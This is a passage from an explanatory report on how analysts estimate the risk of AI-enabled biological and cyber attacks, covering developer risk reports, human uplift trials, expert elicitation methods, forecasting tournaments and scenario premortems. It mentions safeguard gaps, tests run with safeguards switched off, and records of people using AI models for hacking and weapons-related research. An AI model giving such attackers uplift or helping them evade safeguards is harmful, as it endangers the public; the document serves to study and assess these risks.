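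In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that a brief failure of the safeguards would add little risk, because it expects a weapons project to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over that time. It admits that it cannot be confident about this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an attacker may have only one bottleneck left, which a single conversation could remove. Each description probably fits some attackers, but nobody knows how common each kind is.

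In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible". It then discovered that for eleven months its biological safeguards had not covered the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with the models during that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A review found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk. It still raised its rating to "low", and wrote that other unknown gaps now seem more likely.

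The February argument was careful, but its authors did not know that one of its premises was false. Ord and colleagues warned about this kind of error.

The other argument concerns better-resourced groups that might create new weapons far more damaging than past pandemics. Here Anthropic did estimate probabilities, which Mowshowitz reports:

| Question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Would a given actor attempt it? | 1–10% |
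| Would the attempt succeed? | 1–10% |
| Would someone then release the weapon within a decade, on purpose or by accident? | 5–20% |

Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz quotes totals ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, as expected with about ten such actors. The top of that range is 0.2% a year.

Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chances of an attempt and of a release are too low. He argues that attempts are probably already happening, and Anthropic cited evidence in February that some states run secret weapons programs. But a program to make known weapons is not necessarily an attempt at something worse than any past pandemic, so the figures could still be right. His more serious objection suggests that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. The three ranges, as he reports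 them, describe the total danger, but a developer needs to know how much its own models add. That would require a second set of estimates for a world without those models.

A risk rated "low" can also carry large expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% chance of something ten times worse would mean twice as much. That is the pessimistic end of the range, but a reader who saw only the rating would not know the range went that high.

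Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for new weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such groups and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 would seem to have crossed the old threshold. The change may be justified, since nearly any useful research tool significantly helps researchers. But a threshold set in advance is much less useful if a company revises it as its models get close.

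The evidence for the judgment is also thin. Anthropic relies heavily on specialists who work with a model and assess whether its advice shows expert judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's trust can demand an external review of the risk reports but had not done so by August.

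### From a test score to a risk

Suppose a model does well on a test of dangerous abilities. To conclude that it raises the risk of a catastrophe, an analyst needs four more premises:

- The test resembles what an attacker would have to do.
- Someone exists who wants to cause the harm and is in a position to try.
- That person would use AI to do it.
- The other obstacles would not stop them.

Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. He is right that the tests can't show safety, but he overstates what they can show about danger. A high score shows that the model is a hazard, and concluding that it poses a risk requires all four premises.

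### Does the test resemble the task?

In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early study by RAND, a US research organization, in which small teams planned attacks on paper, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models dated from 2023.

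Later trials used stronger models and found very different amounts of uplift.

| Trial | Task | Effect of AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Write a plan in two days | Score of 63%, against 25% without it (2.53 times) | ±13 points on the score |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
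| Hong and colleagues (2026) | Do laboratory work by hand | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, is the study that comes closest to testing the physical work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group finished all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks afterwards gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success with AI, with a 95% interval that includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

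Those percentages represent four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of success, which is the kind of change that matters for a rare catastrophe.

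The gap between the second and third rows suggests that answering questions is a poor substitute for doing the work, but it may also reflect differences in the participants, the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. This is the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. If it matters a lot, a developer who tests only on a computer will overestimate the risk. The laboratory result may not hold for newer models, however, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

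Anthropic's trial shows how much depends on how a developer sets a threshold. The company had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times would call for stronger protections. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53 times, but the uplift would be about three times if the model's true score were 13 points higher. Anthropic added the protections anyway, which was sensible given that uncertainty.

A ratio also depends on the comparison group. If people without the model score 25%, the highest possible uplift is four times. If better search engines or rival chatbots raised that score to 40%, even a perfect plan would score only 2.5 times as high, and no model could reach the threshold. Mowshowitz says he worries less about multipliers of this size than about AI enabling people to do what they could not have done at all. SaferAI's researchers had the same difficulty with attacks whose baseline was zero.

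Cyber tests can resemble the real task much more closely, because breaking into a simulated network, called a cyber range, takes nearly the same actions as breaking into a real network. A model's takeover of a whole range is better evidence of danger than its success on separate puzzles.

A test's conditions limit what it can show. If nobody defends the network during the attack, the result doesn't show whether alert security staff would have stopped it. If the testers switch off the model's safeguards, they can measure what the model can do, but not how often an ordinary customer could get the same help.

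Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 scored far higher than its Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as developing exploits. These scores compare the two models but don't show whether either could carry out a whole attack against a defended network. Developers may act before tests settle that question. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

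Imitating an attacker carries its own risk. Some cyber tests in 2026 reached the systems of real outside companies, as the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic.

### Does the attacker exist, and would he use AI?

No test of a model can answer these questions. Developers look for evidence in their own records of misuse, as Anthropic did with the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda, and attempts to misuse biology or develop conventional weapons.

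For cyberattacks, the cases are good evidence for both premises. The attackers ranged from suspected state agencies to individuals, and most of the hacking operations used AI to carry out or coordinate the work. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. That makes attackers harder to count, since one person with an AI model may look like a large group.

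There is much less evidence for biological weapons. Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to such weapons, according to WDBO (2026), a US broadcaster. This suggests that some people would turn to AI for this purpose. But research that could lead to a weapon may have another aim, and a few attempts don't show how many people are trying or how close any of them came.

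Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate. The cases also leave out misuse that Anthropic didn't notice and misuse of other companies' models. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run, and Zhang points out that these developers can't monitor what people do with them. A careful attacker might prefer such a model for that reason.

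Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and the Mythos series. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, that few attackers had access, or that the attackers who used them escaped notice. The records can't show which of these explanations is correct.

Anthropic also tries to measure uplift in these cases from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. But it can observe only what people did with AI, so an analyst has to judge what they would have done without it. A randomized trial would instead measure a second group working without AI. And because Anthropic shut down the accounts, it may never learn how much harm a successful operation would have caused.

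### Would the other obstacles give way?

The last premise has the least evidence, because testing it fully would mean carrying out the attack. For cyberattacks, the obstacles include active defenders and the difficulty of turning a break-in into deaths or enormous losses. A cyber range without active defenders tests neither obstacle. For biological weapons, the obstacles include everything that separates a plan from a working weapon, and the chance that the police will intervene first.

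Developers can still test for mistakes that would make a project fail. In one of Anthropic's trials, specialists with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan difficult biological work, and graders counted an average of 5.6 critical failures per plan. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would show that the model was below its threshold for dangerous help to experts.

A single critical failure is enough to ruin a plan. If such failures occurred at random and independently, an average of 1.8 per plan would leave about 17% of plans with none, while an average of 5.6 would leave about 0.4% with none. Opus 4.6 therefore passed by a wide margin, but a later model could pass the same test even if one plan in six had no critical failures. That share would probably be higher if some teams were much better than others.

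AI may also weaken several obstacles at once. If 1 attacker in 100 can produce a sound plan, and 1 in 100 of those can carry it out, then 1 in 10,000 succeeds. A model that doubles the share who can produce a sound plan would raise the total to 2 in 10,000. If the model also makes those attackers ten times as likely to carry out the plan, by helping them correct mistakes, the total would be 20 in 10,000. An uplift study that stops at the written plan would give the same result in both cases.

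## Does structured expert judgment do better?

Most of the estimates described so far depended on somebody's judgment. DHS relied on experts for the branches of its event tree, SaferAI asked nine specialists about ransomware, and Anthropic multiplied ranges that its staff had chosen. Where judgment is unavoidable, expert elicitation is meant to improve it through a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities and ranges. These procedures have a fairly good record on quantities that can be checked. On catastrophic misuse, different panels' estimates have differed by a factor of ten or more, and nobody can yet tell which panel is closest.

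### Delphi and IDEA

An ordinary meeting is a poor way to collect estimates, because people tend to defer to whoever is senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Each expert answers the same questions, giving estimates and reasons. The organizers then circulate a summary of the answers and the unsigned reasons, and each expert may revise. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

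Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for working this way. Experts can learn from each other's reasoning without status pressure, and disagreements that come only from reading a question differently tend to disappear. However, experts may also move toward the middle of the group's answers simply because it is the middle. If a panel's answers narrow from 1–40% to 8–12%, the experts may have learned something or just grown tired of being outliers.

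The IDEA protocol, developed by Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues, keeps the anonymous estimates but adds a real conversation. Its name stands for the four steps:

- **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers it privately.
- **Discuss.** The experts see everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means.
- **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
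- **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the final answers mathematically, usually by a simple average, so nobody has to agree.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. SaferAI's specialists answered in the same form. Because experts choose different levels of confidence, the organizers rescale the ranges before combining them. If an expert says 10 to 30, with a best guess of 20 and 50% confidence, the organizers can get an 80% range by stretching each side by 80/50, which gives 4 to 36.

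### Cooke's classical model

Both procedures normally count every expert equally. In his classical model, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions. The analyst asks them ten or more questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two intervals between the values, and 5% above the highest value.

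The analyst compares these expected shares *p* with the actual shares *s* over *N* questions:

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)),

where χ² is a standard statistical distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.

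Suppose three experts answer 20 calibration questions, with invented information scores:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 55% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Expert C claimed that 90% of the true answers would fall within their ranges, but only half did. The analyst now asks a question whose answer nobody knows, and Experts A, B and C give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. The simple average is 30%, while the weighted average is about 15.5%. The weighted average excludes Expert C's estimate because Expert C was badly overconfident on other questions, not because the estimate was unusual.

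### How well has performance weighting worked?

The main review is *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), by Abigail Colson and Cooke. They examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015. When they used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to grade the results, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study.

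That comparison is too generous, because a method will look good on the questions used to tune it. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008 and found no clear advantage over a simple average when he tested the weights on questions left out of the tuning. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weighting still beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good.

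On the questions held back, the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. They scored higher overall because their ranges were about half as wide, by the model's measure of information, and the combined score rewards narrow ranges. Accepting worse calibration for narrower ranges is sensible for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of how fast a pipe corrodes, but it is risky for catastrophes, where the upper end of the range may contain most of the expected harm.

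Another criticism is that the weights often concentrate on one or two experts, so a panel of twelve may mostly reflect the views of two people. Good calibration questions are also hard to write, and Cooke's studies can check experts' answers only to those questions, not to the ones the client wanted answered. The review is good evidence that some experts are measurably better than others and that analysts can identify them with a test. It doesn't show whether those experts would also be better at judging an unprecedented attack.

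### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about which of two small probabilities is right. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and another at 1%, it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the record to favor the first by a factor of 20. Their scores on ordinary accuracy measures would also barely differ. If the penalty is the square of the forecaster's error, they lose 0.000001 and 0.0001 points, respectively, for each such year.

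Testers can check small probabilities by asking about many rare events at once. If someone gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen. Testers can also ask about rare events with good statistics. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of deaths from lightning in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He hopes such questions will show which ways of asking produce better answers. They probably will, but they test whether people can judge the frequency of something that happens every year. Judging an AI-assisted attack requires knowing which steps would defeat an attacker, and a person could be good at one and poor at the other.

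Feedback may also affect how forecasters think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that forecasters are more likely to look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the outcome will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

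### The tournament of 2022

Those findings come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts privately, discussed them in teams and then revised them, with cash prizes for useful arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe before 2100 would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

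Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger puts the final estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. As a ratio, the gap was much wider for engineered diseases. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median biological risk expert gave a 1% chance that one would cause extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. The expert figure rests on very few people, since only seven of the 14 biological risk experts were left by the final survey. The organizers also kept this question out of the discussions, because written arguments might give somebody dangerous ideas, so participants only answered it before and after the tournament. Any panel on catastrophic misuse faces the same difficulty, since the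 arguments that would most help other experts may be too dangerous to write down.

The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave about a 10% chance to an engineered disease killing more than 1% of the world's population in some five-year period. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes, or may have had in mind routes the organizers did not ask about. An attack tree might have helped, because they would have had to say which routes made up the 10%.

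The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts.

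The median of people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. However, individuals did not beat a rule that always predicted no change. The institute says this rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicted that a catastrophe would not happen would likewise have a perfect record until it happened.

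For every danger the organizers examined, the correlation between accuracy on these early questions and views on long-term risk was close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't help them judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as they had hoped it would.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The institute's 2025 study was closer to the question of misuse. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The organizers then asked how the answer would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

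| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do a key piece of dangerous laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

This measures uplift in the form a regulator needs, by comparing the risk with and without a particular ability, and then with and without a particular defense. It also gives developers something to watch for. Most participants expected the first of these abilities to arrive after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Most of the experts were off by at least five years, on a question much easier than the chance of an epidemic.

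Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 people, the median was still 0.3%. That group answered a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion, so its estimate should, if anything, have been higher. The newer participants may have thought the test was weak evidence about real attacks, or the earlier ones may have imagined that an AI able to pass it would also be much better at everything else. In either case, the conditional forecast did not reliably predict what people would believe once the condition was met.

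The later survey also included a test of the forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted biological work with or without AI.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
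| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters had expected too much of AI. The two errors are compatible, because forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves at answering questions and overestimate how much the answers help a beginner in a laboratory. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. One explanation is that experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner, but a single trial can't establish that.

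After seeing the result, 26 participants lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also estimated the probability if a future trial found more uplift. The median was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI.

The group's estimates roughly fit a simple model in which part of the risk is fixed and the rest is proportional to the share of novices who succeed with AI. Estimates of 0.3% at a 5% success rate and 0.7% at 25% imply a fixed part of 0.2% and a variable part that grows from 0.1% to 0.5%. At a 50% success rate, the model gives a total of 1.2%, close to the group's estimate of 1.3%. So the forecasters were consistent, and they apparently thought that most of the present risk has little to do with novices. Part of that risk isn't misuse,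 because Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused.

Participants disagreed widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The range narrowed considerably after participants saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. This may reflect learning or the drift toward the middle that Delphi organizers worry about.

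### What 272 experts said

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest of these exercises, a three-round Delphi study, from September to November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

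On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and organizations carried on as they were. They gave the category closest to misuse, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, a 21% chance. Assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, they lowered that estimate to 12% but still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined probability of a catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high one, because the risks may share causes. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but if the same events would cause all 18, it would be only 10%.

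"Catastrophic" also covers more than the word suggests. It meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The organizers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. But if an expert added up losses across years, a type of crime that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any unusual event. Such a loss would matter a great deal, but it isn't the rare disaster most people would picture from the headline.

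### Why the answers are so far apart

A 21% chance over five years works out to about 4.6% a year, about 15 times the 0.3% in the biological risk studies. Much of this gap comes from differences in the questions the organizers asked.

| Panel | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Engineered disease kills a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 0.8% (median) |
| Tournament biological risk experts | The same | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
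| 46 experts, 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| 272-expert Delphi study | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2025 to 2030 | 21% (mean) |

The last column mixes means and medians. If eight experts out of ten say 1% and the other two say 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report means, and they found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, which is when the two averages diverge. Both are valid, but only the mean is much affected by how worried the minority is.

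The form of the answer probably matters too. Someone with no strong opinion who divides 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, which is close to the highest figures in the Delphi study. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to put a hundredth of a point in the last box. Small changes of wording can also change experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers some questions as "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others as "what is the chance within 25 years?" Both forms should describe the same beliefs, but the researchers gave different forecasts.

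Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, between the medians for superforecasters and experts. The team then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. When the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the new lowest one.

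This is anchoring, in which people adjust their answers toward the numbers they are shown. A list of tiny probabilities pulls answers down, and a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. Some of these people may have meant "extremely unlikely" and had only the survey's numbers to express it. Nobody had repeated the test on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. Both groups would probably be less affected because they have thought about the subject before, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

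Asking about an event may also push estimates up. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's next stage, people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that averaging their answers doesn't always remove the error. The same habit led Nate Silver to underestimate Donald Trump's chances, because he multiplied several such probabilities together. A panel is likely to overestimate the probability of a catastrophe if it estimates it in one step, and to underestimate it if it multiplies the probabilities of ten steps.

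The choice of panel may also skew the results. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Each expert in their study also rated the dangers they had chosen to work on. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with these risks. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a general sense of the world's fragility influenced all their answers.

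Experts who have read the same things also give less independent estimates. Karger recalls that some participants based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that superforecasters replied that this was one man's opinion. If 50 experts all take their figure from the same book, averaging their answers reduces random variation but does not correct any error in the book. A Delphi study can make this worse, because each round gives everyone more of the same reading.

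### The case for asking anyway

Karger defends giving numbers despite these many sources of error, because people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. Once a group has written down 0.3%, a critic can say that it is ten times too low and explain why. He compares this to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have repeated for decades. No single survey is very reliable, but the series shows when opinion changes.

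A study described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in predicting mass atrocities, found that precise numbers improved forecasters' accuracy most when probabilities were very small. However, the example given is 5% versus 2%, which forecasters can learn to tell apart from a few hundred past cases. That many cases would not be enough to tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

Asking experts for probabilities reveals disagreement better than it resolves it. In the tournament, neither side changed its views much after four months of argument. Karger's institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI, with one group putting it at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. It asked them to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one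 percentage point. Karger says the participants understood each other's arguments and still disagreed. He adds that such groups might agree on what to do even when their probabilities are far apart. If so, the time might be better spent asking them to rank safeguards.

### Estimates need scenarios

Risk modeling involves building scenarios and estimating them, and expert elicitation is a method for estimating them. It is the most direct way to get a probability where there are no records, and it can supply the conditional probabilities that an attack tree or a Bayesian network needs. Experts can also answer a question about one step in their own line of work more easily than a question about the whole catastrophe, and their answers are easier to check.

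The organizers of an IDEA or Delphi exercise choose most of the threats on the list before the first round. An expert who has thought of a new route to disaster can add it during discussion, but experts who answer a questionnaire are in much the same position as the students who saw a shortened fault tree. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from an existing catalog, and one of them covers both national weapons programs and a lone attacker with an ordinary AI tool. A developer can't tell from a 21% chance for that category which of the two to defend against.

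Elicitation can't show whether a defense works either. The biological risk experts assumed working safeguards when they said that safeguards would bring the risk back down from 1.25% to 0.4%. Only testers who try to get around the safeguards can find out whether they work.

The method is better for updating a threat model than its poor forecasts suggest. The 2025 study specified a test, a score and the change in risk that would follow, so its readers could see within months that one assumption had failed. Few threat models are that specific about what would prove them wrong. But when an assumption fails, the organizers have to ask the experts again, because the 1.5% was an answer to a hypothetical question, and people may answer differently when the situation is real.

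## What does scenario analysis add?

Experts can estimate only the threats that somebody has already thought of. In scenario analysis, people describe hypothetical events in detail to find, examine or price risks that have not occurred. A good scenario can alert analysts to a catastrophe that appears in no record of past attacks, but it can also make that catastrophe seem more likely than it is.

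### Four uses of a story

| Method | What people do | What they get | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Write several different futures and ask which plans would work in each | Plans that don't depend on one forecast | Companies, security agencies |
| Premortem | Assume a disaster has happened and explain it | Mistakes to correct now | Project teams, researchers |
| War game | Take opposing sides and respond to each other | Moves and responses that planners had not considered | Armed forces, governments |
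| Prescribed disaster scenario | Calculate the losses from an event that someone else has specified | A loss estimate | Insurers and the officials who oversee them |

Scenario planners consider many possible futures instead of trying to pick the most likely one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticizes "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank threats by likelihood and impact, because experts on AI disagree too much for the ranking to be reliable. The alternative is to look for abilities that would help in many scenarios. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better prepared whether the outage is caused by criminals, a foreign state or a construction crew that accidentally cuts a cable.

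Security agencies already plan this way. Helgeland and colleagues, in *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, note that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published scenarios of malicious AI use up to 2030. Leiden University's *Innovating terrorism with AI* (2024) describes a closed workshop in The Hague where 26 experts from eleven countries imagined how terrorists might exploit AI.

In a war game, an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another, which the fixed probabilities in DHS's event tree did not allow. But the outcome of each game depends on its few players, so if the attackers win three games out of ten, that doesn't mean real attackers would succeed 30% of the time.

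*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately rehearsed what would follow a catastrophic AI event, which they expect to be a cyberattack. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning mainly concerns the political aftermath, especially how to educate members of Congress, so it probably reveals little about how an attack would happen.

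The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem as a way for team members to criticize a plan without seeming disloyal. In a 2007 article, he wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they measured the number and kinds of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. They also found that treating the outcome as certain mattered more than placing it in the past. A premortem therefore probably gives a team more ideas, but the team still has to check them.

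### A premortem on AI-enabled terrorism

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) applies the method to misuse. Stephen Casper and three coauthors ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI.

Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group took its threshold for a major attack from AI laws. The figures match those in California's law. He hoped the paper would help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, speed up an informed discussion of how to prevent the next. The second aim is sensible, because officials often act in a hurry after a disaster, and a list of likely mistakes is more credible if someone wrote it beforehand.

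The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Readers can check them only after an attack. Until then, the predictions can't show whether the risk is rising or falling.

Some predictions may also be hard to prove wrong. Casper told Pazzanese that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which its developer keeps on its own servers. The only other possibility is a closed-weight model with good safeguards, and few people would call the safeguards good after a successful attack. A prediction that chose between open and closed models would be easier to prove wrong and more informative.

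### Pricing an attack that has not happened

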